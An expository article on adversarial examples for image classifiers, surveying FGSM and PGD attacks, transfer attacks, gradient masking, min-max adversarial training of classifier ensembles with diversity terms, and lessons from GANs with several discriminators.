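# Training ensembles of classifiers to disagree under attack: min-max methods and their effect on transfer attacks

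## Adversarial examples, transfer attacks and min-max training

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, called its members. Researchers have tried to make ensembles harder to fool by training the members against an attacker that looks for inputs that mislead all of them. The members learn to label those inputs correctly and to develop different weaknesses. Researchers hope that an attack made on one member will then fail on the rest.

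### Small changes, and who can make them

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would alter the label. They found one for every image and every network they tried, often too small for a person to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

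Most later work fixes a limit first and asks whether any change within it causes an error. An adversarial example for a classifier $f$, at an image $x$ with true label $y$, is then an image $x'$ with

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it is often 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The digits stay readable under this much larger change because they are nearly pure black and white. Some papers limit the Euclidean length of the change instead, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

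Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or no knowledge and perhaps the ability to submit queries. In practice, a white-box attack on a classifier uses the target's own parameters and gradients. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, further separate black-box attackers who query the target and read its output scores from those who see only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the example on a surrogate, a model under their control, without any contact with the target, and then uses it on the target.

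A transfer attack can succeed even when the surrogate is not very accurate. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack on a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. The researchers started with 150 images, added synthetic ones, and labeled them all using the service's answers. The surrogate they trained on this data reached only 81.2% accuracy, but the hosted model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples crafted on the surrogate at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

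### One step or many

An attacker usually finds adversarial examples by following the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true label. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

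The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For each pixel, the sign of the gradient indicates whether brightening or darkening raises the loss, and the method moves every pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in that direction. A linear model gives the simplest explanation of why such a crude step works. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, the step shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images.

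Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The attack increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. It usually starts from a random point within the budget. The extra steps make it stronger than FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

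Plain PGD can still miss adversarial examples, often because its step size is badly chosen. A common stronger test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no hand-set parameters. It combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with the white-box attack FAB and the query-based Square Attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on more than fifty published models and cut the measured accuracy of thirteen by more than ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen defences with attacks fitted to each and concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

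### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most on a given image. The outer minimization finds the parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, no allowed attack would work.

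Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a network of useful size. The loss has many local maxima as a function of $\delta$, and gradient steps climb toward a nearby one, which may not be the highest. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima they found were far apart but had very similar loss values, which suggests that gradient methods rarely miss a much worse attack, though isolated higher maxima could exist. In practice, each training step therefore runs a short attack (seven PGD steps in their CIFAR-10 work) and then updates the network on the attacked images as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies that update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, so the evidence for the method is that the loss does fall during training.

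Because of this approximation, training can lower the measured loss either by making the network classify every perturbation within the budget correctly or by making the attack less effective. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that training against one-step attacks tends towards the second outcome: the loss surface becomes sharply curved around the data, and the gradient there no longer points towards the perturbations that most increase the loss. In this effect, called gradient masking, the model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby.

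Gradient masking can have trivial causes. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but it pushes the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1, and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in roughly this state. PGD was ineffective against it until they scaled the scores back down.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and partly broke the seventh. They list several warning signs of masking: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or allowing larger perturbations does not raise the success rate. Adversarial training with PGD showed none of these signs.

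Transfer attacks are one way around gradient masking, because the attacker takes gradients from a different model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports that defensive distillation stopped FGSM attacks computed on the defended network but not those computed on a surrogate. Masking is also a concern for ensembles, because a training loss that rewards members for having unusual gradients may well produce uninformative ones.

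### Why one perturbation fools many models

Two common ways to combine an ensemble's members are averaging and voting. Averaging takes the mean of the probabilities that the members assign to each label and picks the label with the highest mean. Voting picks the label that the most members choose. The two methods can give different answers under attack. Suppose three members must label a picture of a cat as either cat or dog. Two members give cat 55%, and the third, which the attacker has fooled, gives dog 99%. Voting returns cat by two to one, while averaging returns dog with 63%. Averaging is also smooth, so a white-box attacker can differentiate through it. A vote count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. This hampers a naive attack but doesn't make the members more robust, and the attacker can raise the members' losses instead.

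Either rule helps only if the members fail on different inputs, and ordinary training does not make them do so. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one, so attacking a single member was almost as effective as attacking them all.

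Their explanation follows from the linear picture. A perturbation's effect depends mainly on its direction, and it harms any model whose loss gradient has a positive dot product with it. Models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar effective weights, and hence similar gradients. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, support this with an experiment on ten identical networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. Perturbations of the input image worked about as well on networks outside the attack as on those the attack used, but perturbations of a network's internal activations mostly did not transfer. The networks computed nearly the same function in different ways internally, so internal differences between networks don't show that they have different weaknesses. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial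 Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose that transfer arises because networks pack more concepts into their activations than they have dimensions. This makes the concepts interfere, and similar training data lead to similar interference.

Adversarial examples often fail to transfer. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, examples crafted on the network ResNet-50 with a basic many-step version of FGSM fooled that network 99.6% of the time, VGG-16 (another convolutional network) 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, only 7.5% of the time. A better method of computing the gradients raised the last two figures to 84.6% and 46.3%. A low transfer rate may therefore be due only to a weak attack method or the wrong surrogate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors* (2026) found that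 success depended heavily on the pairing of surrogate and target, so one failed transfer is weak evidence that the target is robust.

Adversarial examples made on one adversarially trained model can transfer well to another. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 86.0% accuracy against PGD examples from a normally trained copy of itself, but only 64.2% against examples from an independently trained robust copy. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made on adversarially trained models transfer well to other such models, while those made on standard models are more specific to their source. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that robust classifiers become sensitive in the same input regions even across architectures, so plain PGD transfers among them about as well as a specialised transfer attack. If this holds generally, training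 every ensemble member to be robust pushes the members towards shared weaknesses, and the loss needs another term to push them apart.

### The objective and its variants

That something is the diversity term. With $N$ members $f_1,\dots,f_N$, the general form of the training problem is

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_i(x+\delta^*), y\big) \;-\; \lambda\, D\big(f_1,\dots,f_N;\, x+\delta^*, y\big)\Big],$$

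$$\text{where}\quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_i(x+\delta), y\big).$$

Training minimises the members' classification loss on attacked inputs minus $\lambda D$, where $D$ measures how much the members differ and $\lambda$ is a weight. The attacker maximises the summed loss of all members. With one member and $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary adversarial training. With $\lambda$ above zero, it is no longer strictly a min-max problem, because the attacker's objective does not include $D$.

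No standard algorithm uses exactly this loss. The formula describes a family of methods, and most published ones drop or change some part of it. They differ mainly in three choices.

- **How the attacker works.** It can be a search such as PGD, which starts afresh on every image, or a neural network that learns to produce perturbations. A learned attacker brings the scheme close to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make data that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real data.
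- **Whether the attacked models are frozen or live.** Frozen models keep fixed parameters and only supply attacks. Live ones learn in response. The name "ensemble adversarial training" covers both: Tramèr and colleagues used it for training one model on attacks from frozen others, and later authors also use it for adversarially training a whole ensemble.
- **What counts as disagreement.** $D$ can compare the members' output probabilities, the directions of their gradients, or the sets of inputs that fool them.

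"Disagreement" is a slightly misleading word here, since all members should give the correct label on both clean and attacked images. The diversity term therefore has to act on differences other than the predicted label. For example, two members can both assign 90% probability to cat, while one puts the remaining 10% on dog and the other puts it on fox. Members can also agree on every output and still have gradients that point in different directions.

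The gradient version of the term can block transfer between members by making their gradients perpendicular, but still leave the ensemble open to a joint attack. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the loss gradients of two members at the same image, and let the attacker take a small step of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ along $g_1$. To a first approximation, the second member's loss changes by $\varepsilon\, g_1 \cdot g_2 / \|g_1\|$, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. But an attacker who can see both members can take a step of the same length along $g_1 + g_2$. If the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, each member's loss then rises $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, as much as it would under an attack on that member alone.

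## GANs with several discriminators, 2014 to 2021

Researchers in image generation trained one generator against several discriminators, which is a close precedent for jointly attacking several networks that keep learning. Some of their findings apply to ensembles of classifiers, but the rest don't because the two games have different goals.

### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN. Its generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. Its discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that the image came from the real data. Both networks train on one objective:

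$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator assigns real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it assigns generated images a low probability. Discriminator updates raise the sum, and generator updates lower it through the second term, the only one that depends on the generator. The generator never receives a real image, so everything it learns about real images comes through the discriminator's gradient.

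For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the distributions of real and generated images. Putting $D^*$ into the objective gives $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 when they are identical to $\log 2$ when they do not overlap. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then returns 1/2 for every image. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

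The proof that training reaches this point assumes that the discriminator becomes optimal at every step and that the generator can produce any distribution. In practice, both networks are limited in size, and training alternates between a few discriminator updates (Goodfellow and colleagues used one) and one generator update. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore classifies the usual GAN training methods as practical methods that do not solve the game exactly.

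### Two ways the training fails

A generator can learn almost nothing from a discriminator that is too good. Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, so the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The discriminator typically converts a score $a$ to a probability, $D = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. If the generator minimises $\log(1-D)$, the derivative with respect to the score is $-D$. When the discriminator gives a generated image a 1% chance of being real, this gradient is only 1% of its maximum size. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator minimise $-\log D(G(z))$ instead, whose derivative is $-(1-D)$, or $-0.99$ in this example.

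Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that changing the logarithm does not remove the problem. Real images appear to occupy a low-dimensional part of the space of all pixel values, and so do a generator's outputs. Two such sets hardly overlap, so a perfect discriminator exists, and its output is flat almost everywhere on both sets. As the discriminator in training approaches the perfect one, the generator's gradient under the original loss shrinks to zero.

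They checked this by training a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing the generator and training a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. After 4,000 steps the generator's gradient had fallen by five orders of magnitude in what they call the best case. With $-\log D$, the gradients grew larger and noisier instead, and updates based on them made the images worse.

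The other failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image, such as two of the ten digits. This happens because the loss is computed separately for each generated image. If the discriminator is fixed, the generator minimizes its loss by producing the image that the discriminator scores as most realistic, regardless of the random input. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator moves to another.

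*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) explains that the discriminator trains only on the generator's current output, and new updates overwrite what it learned about earlier output, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The generator can then cycle back to images that the discriminator once rejected. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, found that catastrophic forgetting can stop a GAN from converging even though the real data never change.

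Both problems have persisted. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Air Shower Simulation* (2025) reports that a GAN trained on simulated particle showers covered different parts of the data at different points in training. The researchers combined 57 saved copies of the generator to cover more of the data.

### Feedback from several discriminators

Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016), in *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (GMAN), trained one generator against $N$ discriminators. Each discriminator $D_i$ maximises its own objective $V_i = V(D_i, G)$, and the generator minimises a combination of them, $F(V_1,\dots,V_N)$. If $F$ is the maximum, the generator trains only against the discriminator that is currently best. The softer version is a weighted average:

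$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i V_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\lambda V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda V_j}}.$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is the strictness of the feedback, not the diversity weight of the previous section. At $\lambda = 0$ all discriminators count equally, and as $\lambda$ grows the average approaches the maximum. A self-adjusting variant trains $\lambda$ along with the generator and adds a small reward for raising it.

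Averaging helps with the vanishing signal because the generator loses its gradient only if every discriminator confidently rejects the same image, which becomes less likely as $N$ grows. Durugkar and colleagues could therefore use the original $\log(1-D)$ loss. They made the discriminators differ without a diversity term, by varying the networks' sizes and dropout rates (dropout switches off random units during training) and giving each discriminator a different part of every batch.

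On MNIST, five discriminators brought training to a steady state in about half as many steps as one, but final quality improved less clearly. In a comparison that scored each generator against its rivals' discriminators, the self-adjusting variant came first with 0.184. An ordinary GAN scored 0.030, ahead of both the plain average (0.005) and the maximum, which trains the generator against the strictest discriminator (−0.091). The CIFAR-10 comparison used the Inception score, in which a pretrained classifier rates how recognisable and varied the images are. Five discriminators scored between 5.96 and 6.00, against 5.74 for one discriminator with the $-\log D$ loss. Real images score about 11.2.

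Durugkar and colleagues also considered GMAN robust to mode collapse, because a single repeated image would satisfy one discriminator at the expense of the others. Later experiments cast doubt on this. Mordido, Yang and Meinel (2018), in *Dropout-GAN*, saw clear traces of mode collapse on CIFAR-10 with a fixed set of discriminators, whatever its size. Their remedy was to change the set on every batch:

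$$\min_G \max_{D_1,\dots,D_N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \delta_k\, V(D_k, G), \qquad \delta_k \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-d).$$

Each $\delta_k$ is a random switch that equals 0 with probability $d$, in which case the generator gets no feedback from discriminator $k$ for that batch. If all the switches are 0, the algorithm picks one discriminator at random. All the discriminators still update on every batch.

They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained network's activations on generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and it rises when the generator fails to produce some kinds of image. The table shows the lowest FID in each setting.

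| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discriminator | 21.7 | 104.2 | 53.4 |
| 2 discriminators, $d=0$ | 24.9 | 106.5 | 52.5 |
| 2 discriminators, $d=0.5$ | 22.1 | 103.2 | 45.9 |
| 10 discriminators, $d=0$ | 22.6 | 99.9 | 43.9 |
| 10 discriminators, $d=0.5$ | 18.2 | 88.6 | 40.7 |

Increasing the number of discriminators from one to ten improved results on CIFAR-10 and CelebA but not on MNIST. Randomly omitting discriminators then improved results on all three datasets. Dropout-GAN's advantage over GMAN is less certain. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10 with five discriminators, Dropout-GAN's Inception score was 6.05 (standard deviation 0.15) and GMAN's best was 6.00 (standard deviation 0.19).

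### Discriminators with different jobs

Random omission changes which discriminators the generator faces, but they all still do the same task. Mordido, Yang and Meinel (2020), in *microbatchGAN*, gave each one a different task. They split every batch of generated images into $N$ shares and assigned share $B_k$ to discriminator $D_k$:

$$\min_G \max_{D_1,\dots,D_N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D_k(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \in B_k}[\log(1-D_k(G(z)))] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{z' \notin B_k}[\log D_k(G(z'))] \Big).$$

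The first two terms are the ordinary GAN objective. The third rewards $D_k$ for giving a high probability to generated images outside its share. When $\alpha > 0$, each discriminator therefore learns to separate its own share from both real images and the other generated images.

The generator, by contrast, lowers its loss when $D_k$ gives a high probability to images in $B_k$ and a low probability to images outside it. It can't do both by repeating a single image. Mordido and colleagues proved that, with the discriminators frozen and $\alpha > 0$, the generator must produce different images for different random inputs to minimise its loss fully. The guarantee is weak because two different images are enough to meet this requirement for any one discriminator, and neither has to be realistic.

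In a small experiment with eight discriminators and data points in eight clusters on a plane, the results depended heavily on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ the generator collapsed onto one cluster. Between 0.1 and 0.5 it eventually covered all eight. At 0.6 and above it never produced realistic points. When $\alpha$ was learned during generator training, it rose rapidly, and the loss fell through variety alone. The final method keeps $\alpha$ below 1 and makes it grow slowly.

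On CIFAR-10, the lowest FID was 84.8 with one discriminator, about 91 with two and 77.7 with ten. In a separate test with a larger network, two discriminators raised the Inception score from 5.92 to 6.77. D2GAN, which uses two discriminators with opposite objectives, had already reached 7.15, though with a different architecture.

All these methods fix the number of discriminators in advance. *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training* (Mangalam and Garg, British Machine Vision Conference, 2021) starts with one and adds more when there are signs of forgetting. The method keeps a few real images as test cases, at most one of each kind. If the highest score any discriminator gives a test image exceeds the average score by a set factor, the generator has probably stopped producing images of that kind, and the algorithm adds a discriminator. The factor rises with each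 addition, so later additions are harder to trigger.

Each training image updates only one discriminator. If $r(i)$ and $s(i)$ are the discriminators responsible for the $i$-th real image $x_i$ and generated image $\hat{x}_i$, the discriminators maximise

$$\sum_i \min\big(0,\, f_{r(i)}(x_i)-1\big) \;-\; \max\big(0,\, f_{s(i)}(\hat{x}_i)+1\big),$$

where $f$ is a score instead of a probability. This pushes scores for real images above 1 and scores for generated images below −1. The algorithm assigns real images at random. It usually assigns a generated image to the discriminator that gives it the lowest score, so a discriminator that already recognises one kind of fake keeps training on it. The generator, in turn, learns from a weighted average of all the scores, with the most weight on the lowest.

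Mangalam and Garg tested for forgetting on Stacked MNIST, which combines three digits in each image and so has 1,000 kinds of image. At intervals they trained a small classifier on the discriminator's internal features. With one discriminator, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to the level obtained with features from an untrained network, and the generator then collapsed completely. With added discriminators, accuracy rose and the generator covered nearly all the kinds. In their main comparison, their method raised the number covered from about 850 to all 1,000, and D2GAN also covered all 1,000.

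The method also improved much stronger generators. For BigGAN on CIFAR-10, it lowered FID from 8.94 to 6.11. The best results used at most three added discriminators. Settings that produced more than seven raised FID to 14.23, much worse than BigGAN alone.

Differences between discriminators can also harm training. *Sign Language Video Synthesis via Loss-Guided Multi-Expert GANs* (2026) describes a GAN with three discriminators that was unstable early in training. Without a correction, one discriminator effectively provided all the useful training signal and the other two added noise. The paper corrects this by adding a term, with a weight of 10%, that pulls each discriminator towards the average of all three, which is the opposite of what a diversity term does.

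### How the attack game differs

Ensemble training replaces the GAN's generator with an attacker and its discriminators with classifiers, which changes almost everything else about the game.

| | GAN with several discriminators | Attack on several classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Players | One generator, $N$ discriminators | One attacker, $N$ members |
| Attacking side receives | Random numbers and the discriminators' gradients | A real image, its true label and the members' gradients |
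| Judging side receives | Real and generated images | Attacked images, often with clean ones |
| Limit on the attacking side | None: any image is allowed | A change within the budget $\varepsilon$ |
| Task of the judging side | Tell real from generated | Predict the true class |
| Desired end state | Every discriminator returns 1/2 | Every member gives the correct label |
| Kept after training | The generator | The members |

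The members have a correct answer to learn because the attacker's budget is small enough that the original label still applies. An attacker with no limit could replace a cat with a dog, and no classifier could then be expected to answer "cat". *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), which trains a generator to attack classifiers, makes the same distinction between labelling images and telling generated data from real data. Its game involves only ordinary classification of attacked images.

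Successful GAN training ends with discriminators that can do no better than guess, whereas a successful defence ends with classifiers that the attacker can no longer fool. Researchers also evaluate the GAN's generator and discard the discriminators, so an improved FID is no evidence that several discriminators are harder to fool than one.

### Rob-GAN, where the two games meet

Liu and Hsieh, in *Rob-GAN*, trained a generator, a discriminator and a PGD attacker together. Their discriminator has two outputs: whether the image is real, and which class it belongs to. The attacker perturbs each real image before the discriminator receives it, while the generator supplies artificial images with chosen labels. With $L_S$ as the log-likelihood of the correct real-or-generated answer, and $L_C$ as that of the correct class, the players' aims are

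$$\text{discriminator: } \max\; L_S + L_C^{\text{real}}, \qquad \text{generator: } \max\; L_C^{\text{gen}} - L_S.$$

Liu and Hsieh expected the generator and adversarial training to help each other. Adversarial training flattens a classifier's loss around the training images, but they found that the loss around test images grew steeper as training went on. A generator can keep supplying new labelled images to train on. When the discriminator's output is steep, a tiny change in the generator's weights can turn a rejected image into an accepted one without making it more realistic, so the generator improves slowly. Training the discriminator against an attacker makes its output less sensitive to small changes.

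After joint training, they trained the class output further on attacked real and generated images. They then compared its robustness to PGD with that of an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. Attack budgets are on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, so 0.08 is about 10 on the 0–255 scale.

| Data | Budget | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 81.5% | 81.1% |
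| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 53.7% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 23.6% | 30.3% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0 | 20.1% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.03 | 8.3% | 13.7% |

Liu and Hsieh report that adding the attacker also helped the generator, making GAN training converge three to seven times faster. On the ImageNet subset, their generator exceeded the Inception score of SN-GAN, a strong GAN of the time, within 25 passes through the data at 64 pixels and within 50 at 128 pixels.

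Liu and Hsieh measured robustness only with PGD and expected other gradient-based attacks to give the same results. AutoAttack later lowered the measured accuracy of many published defences, so the absolute figures may be too high. The gain over ordinary adversarial training is more credible because both networks faced the same attack. But Rob-GAN has only one classifier and no diversity term, and its generator supplies extra data instead of perturbations. It shows that GAN training and adversarial training can share a network, but provides no evidence about transfer between ensemble members.

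### Which lessons carry over

The smoothing effect of several discriminators carries over to ensembles of classifiers under attack. When an attacker maximises cross-entropy, the signal it gets from each member is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the member gives the true label. This signal fades when the member is confident and correct, just as a generator's signal fades when a discriminator confidently rejects its images. If the attacker sums the losses of several members, it keeps a usable gradient as long as one of them is unsure, so the members train on stronger attacks.

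Durugkar and colleagues softened the discriminators' feedback in GMAN because they wanted a good generator. This does not help when training an ensemble against attacks, because the goal there is to produce good classifiers, and making the attacker's task easier only leaves them less prepared.

When the attacker is a trained network, members that train only on its current perturbations may forget how to resist earlier ones, which the attacker can then use again. PGD should be less prone to this cycle because it runs a new search against the current members for every image. Adding specialists, as Mangalam and Garg did, would probably not solve the problem for classifiers, because a member that resists only some attacks is vulnerable to the rest, and under majority voting most members must resist any given attack.

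microbatchGAN's way of creating differences does not carry over either. It trains discriminators to give contradictory answers about the same generated image, which is harmless because nobody uses them afterwards. The equivalent for classifiers would be to train some members to give a wrong label. Its experience with $\alpha$ is still relevant, since a diversity term with too much weight can lower the loss while the main task fails.

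GANs and the attack game differ most in how to interpret a vanishing gradient. A GAN generator that stops learning produces bad images, so the failure is visible. When an attacker stops making progress, the defence appears to have succeeded, but gradient masking can produce the same result. A low training loss alone therefore does not show that the ensemble's members are robust.

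## Training on attacks from frozen models, 2017

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues traced gradient masking to one-step adversarial training and proposed a remedy. Their version of ensemble adversarial training trains only one classifier, taking some of the attacks from other networks whose parameters stay fixed. It has no diversity term and discards the frozen networks after training. It is still relevant to ensembles because it tests what several sources of attack add to the training of a single model.

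### The degenerate minimum

Training against a one-step attack replaces the inner maximisation of adversarial training with the output of FGSM:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\big].$$

A sufficiently flexible network can bring this loss close to zero by becoming robust:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \;\approx\; 0.$$

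It can also do so by weakening the attack:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y).$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate global minimum. It exists because the parameters $\theta$ affect both the classification and the attack, since FGSM computes its step from the same network's gradient. Suppose brightening a certain pixel would raise the loss steeply, except very close to the original image, where the loss slopes the other way. FGSM measures the slope at the original image, so it darkens the pixel by the full budget and produces an image that doesn't fool the network. The training loss is then low even though brightening the pixel would have fooled the network.

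This differs from ordinary overfitting to a known attack. A network that had only learned to recognise FGSM images would still generate images that fool other networks, whereas in the degenerate case the images it generates are weak against all networks.

### Evidence on ImageNet

The main test case was an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They generated the training attacks with a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, changing each pixel value by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. The network resisted one-step attacks but not many-step ones. Its makers expected it to withstand transfer attacks too, because many-step attacks transferred poorly between models.

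Tramèr and colleagues first measured how close the one-step attack came to the maximum possible loss. Because the true maximum is unknown, they compared the attack with a many-step one on 1,000 test images. The one-step attack reached 19% of the many-step loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. For a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, the ratio fell from 17% to 8%. The directions of the two attacks also became less similar after training, with the cosine of the angle between them falling from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger in the trained Inception v3 (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so a flat loss surface could not explain these results.

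Transfer attacks also suggested masking. The trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images when attacked with its own gradients but 36.3% when attacked with those of an undefended Inception v4, and a higher error rate on transferred attacks is a warning sign of masking. Attacks made on the trained Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for attacks made on the ordinary Inception v3.

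If the misleading slope covers only a small region around the image, an attacker can get past it by moving away before computing the gradient. The random-step attack does this:

$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(r), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,x',y)\big),$$

where $r$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and $\alpha$ is half the budget. The attack still computes only one gradient, and the total change stays within $\varepsilon$. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues used the least-likely-class version of the gradient step. The random start raised the trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. The ordinary Inception v3 had less to lose, and its error rose from 69.6% to 80.0%.

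An attack with two gradient steps produced an error of only 58.3% on the trained network, so a random first step helped the attacker more than one that followed the network's gradient. However, the random step made the attack transfer less well, so it is more useful for revealing a masked gradient than for fooling an unknown model.

### One-step training after 2017

Training against the random-step attack was not an effective defense at first. A digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way correctly classified over 90% of random-step examples but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

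In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) traced the failure to details of the attack. With $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$, every pixel changes by $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $+\varepsilon$, so the network never trains on anything in between. They instead drew the starting point uniformly from the whole permitted range and then took a full-sized gradient step. Over ten random seeds on MNIST, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with the original recipe (standard deviation 36 points) and 86.2% with theirs (standard deviation below one point). On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the random start raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44.0%, but doubling the gradient step reduced it to zero again. They named this sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting.

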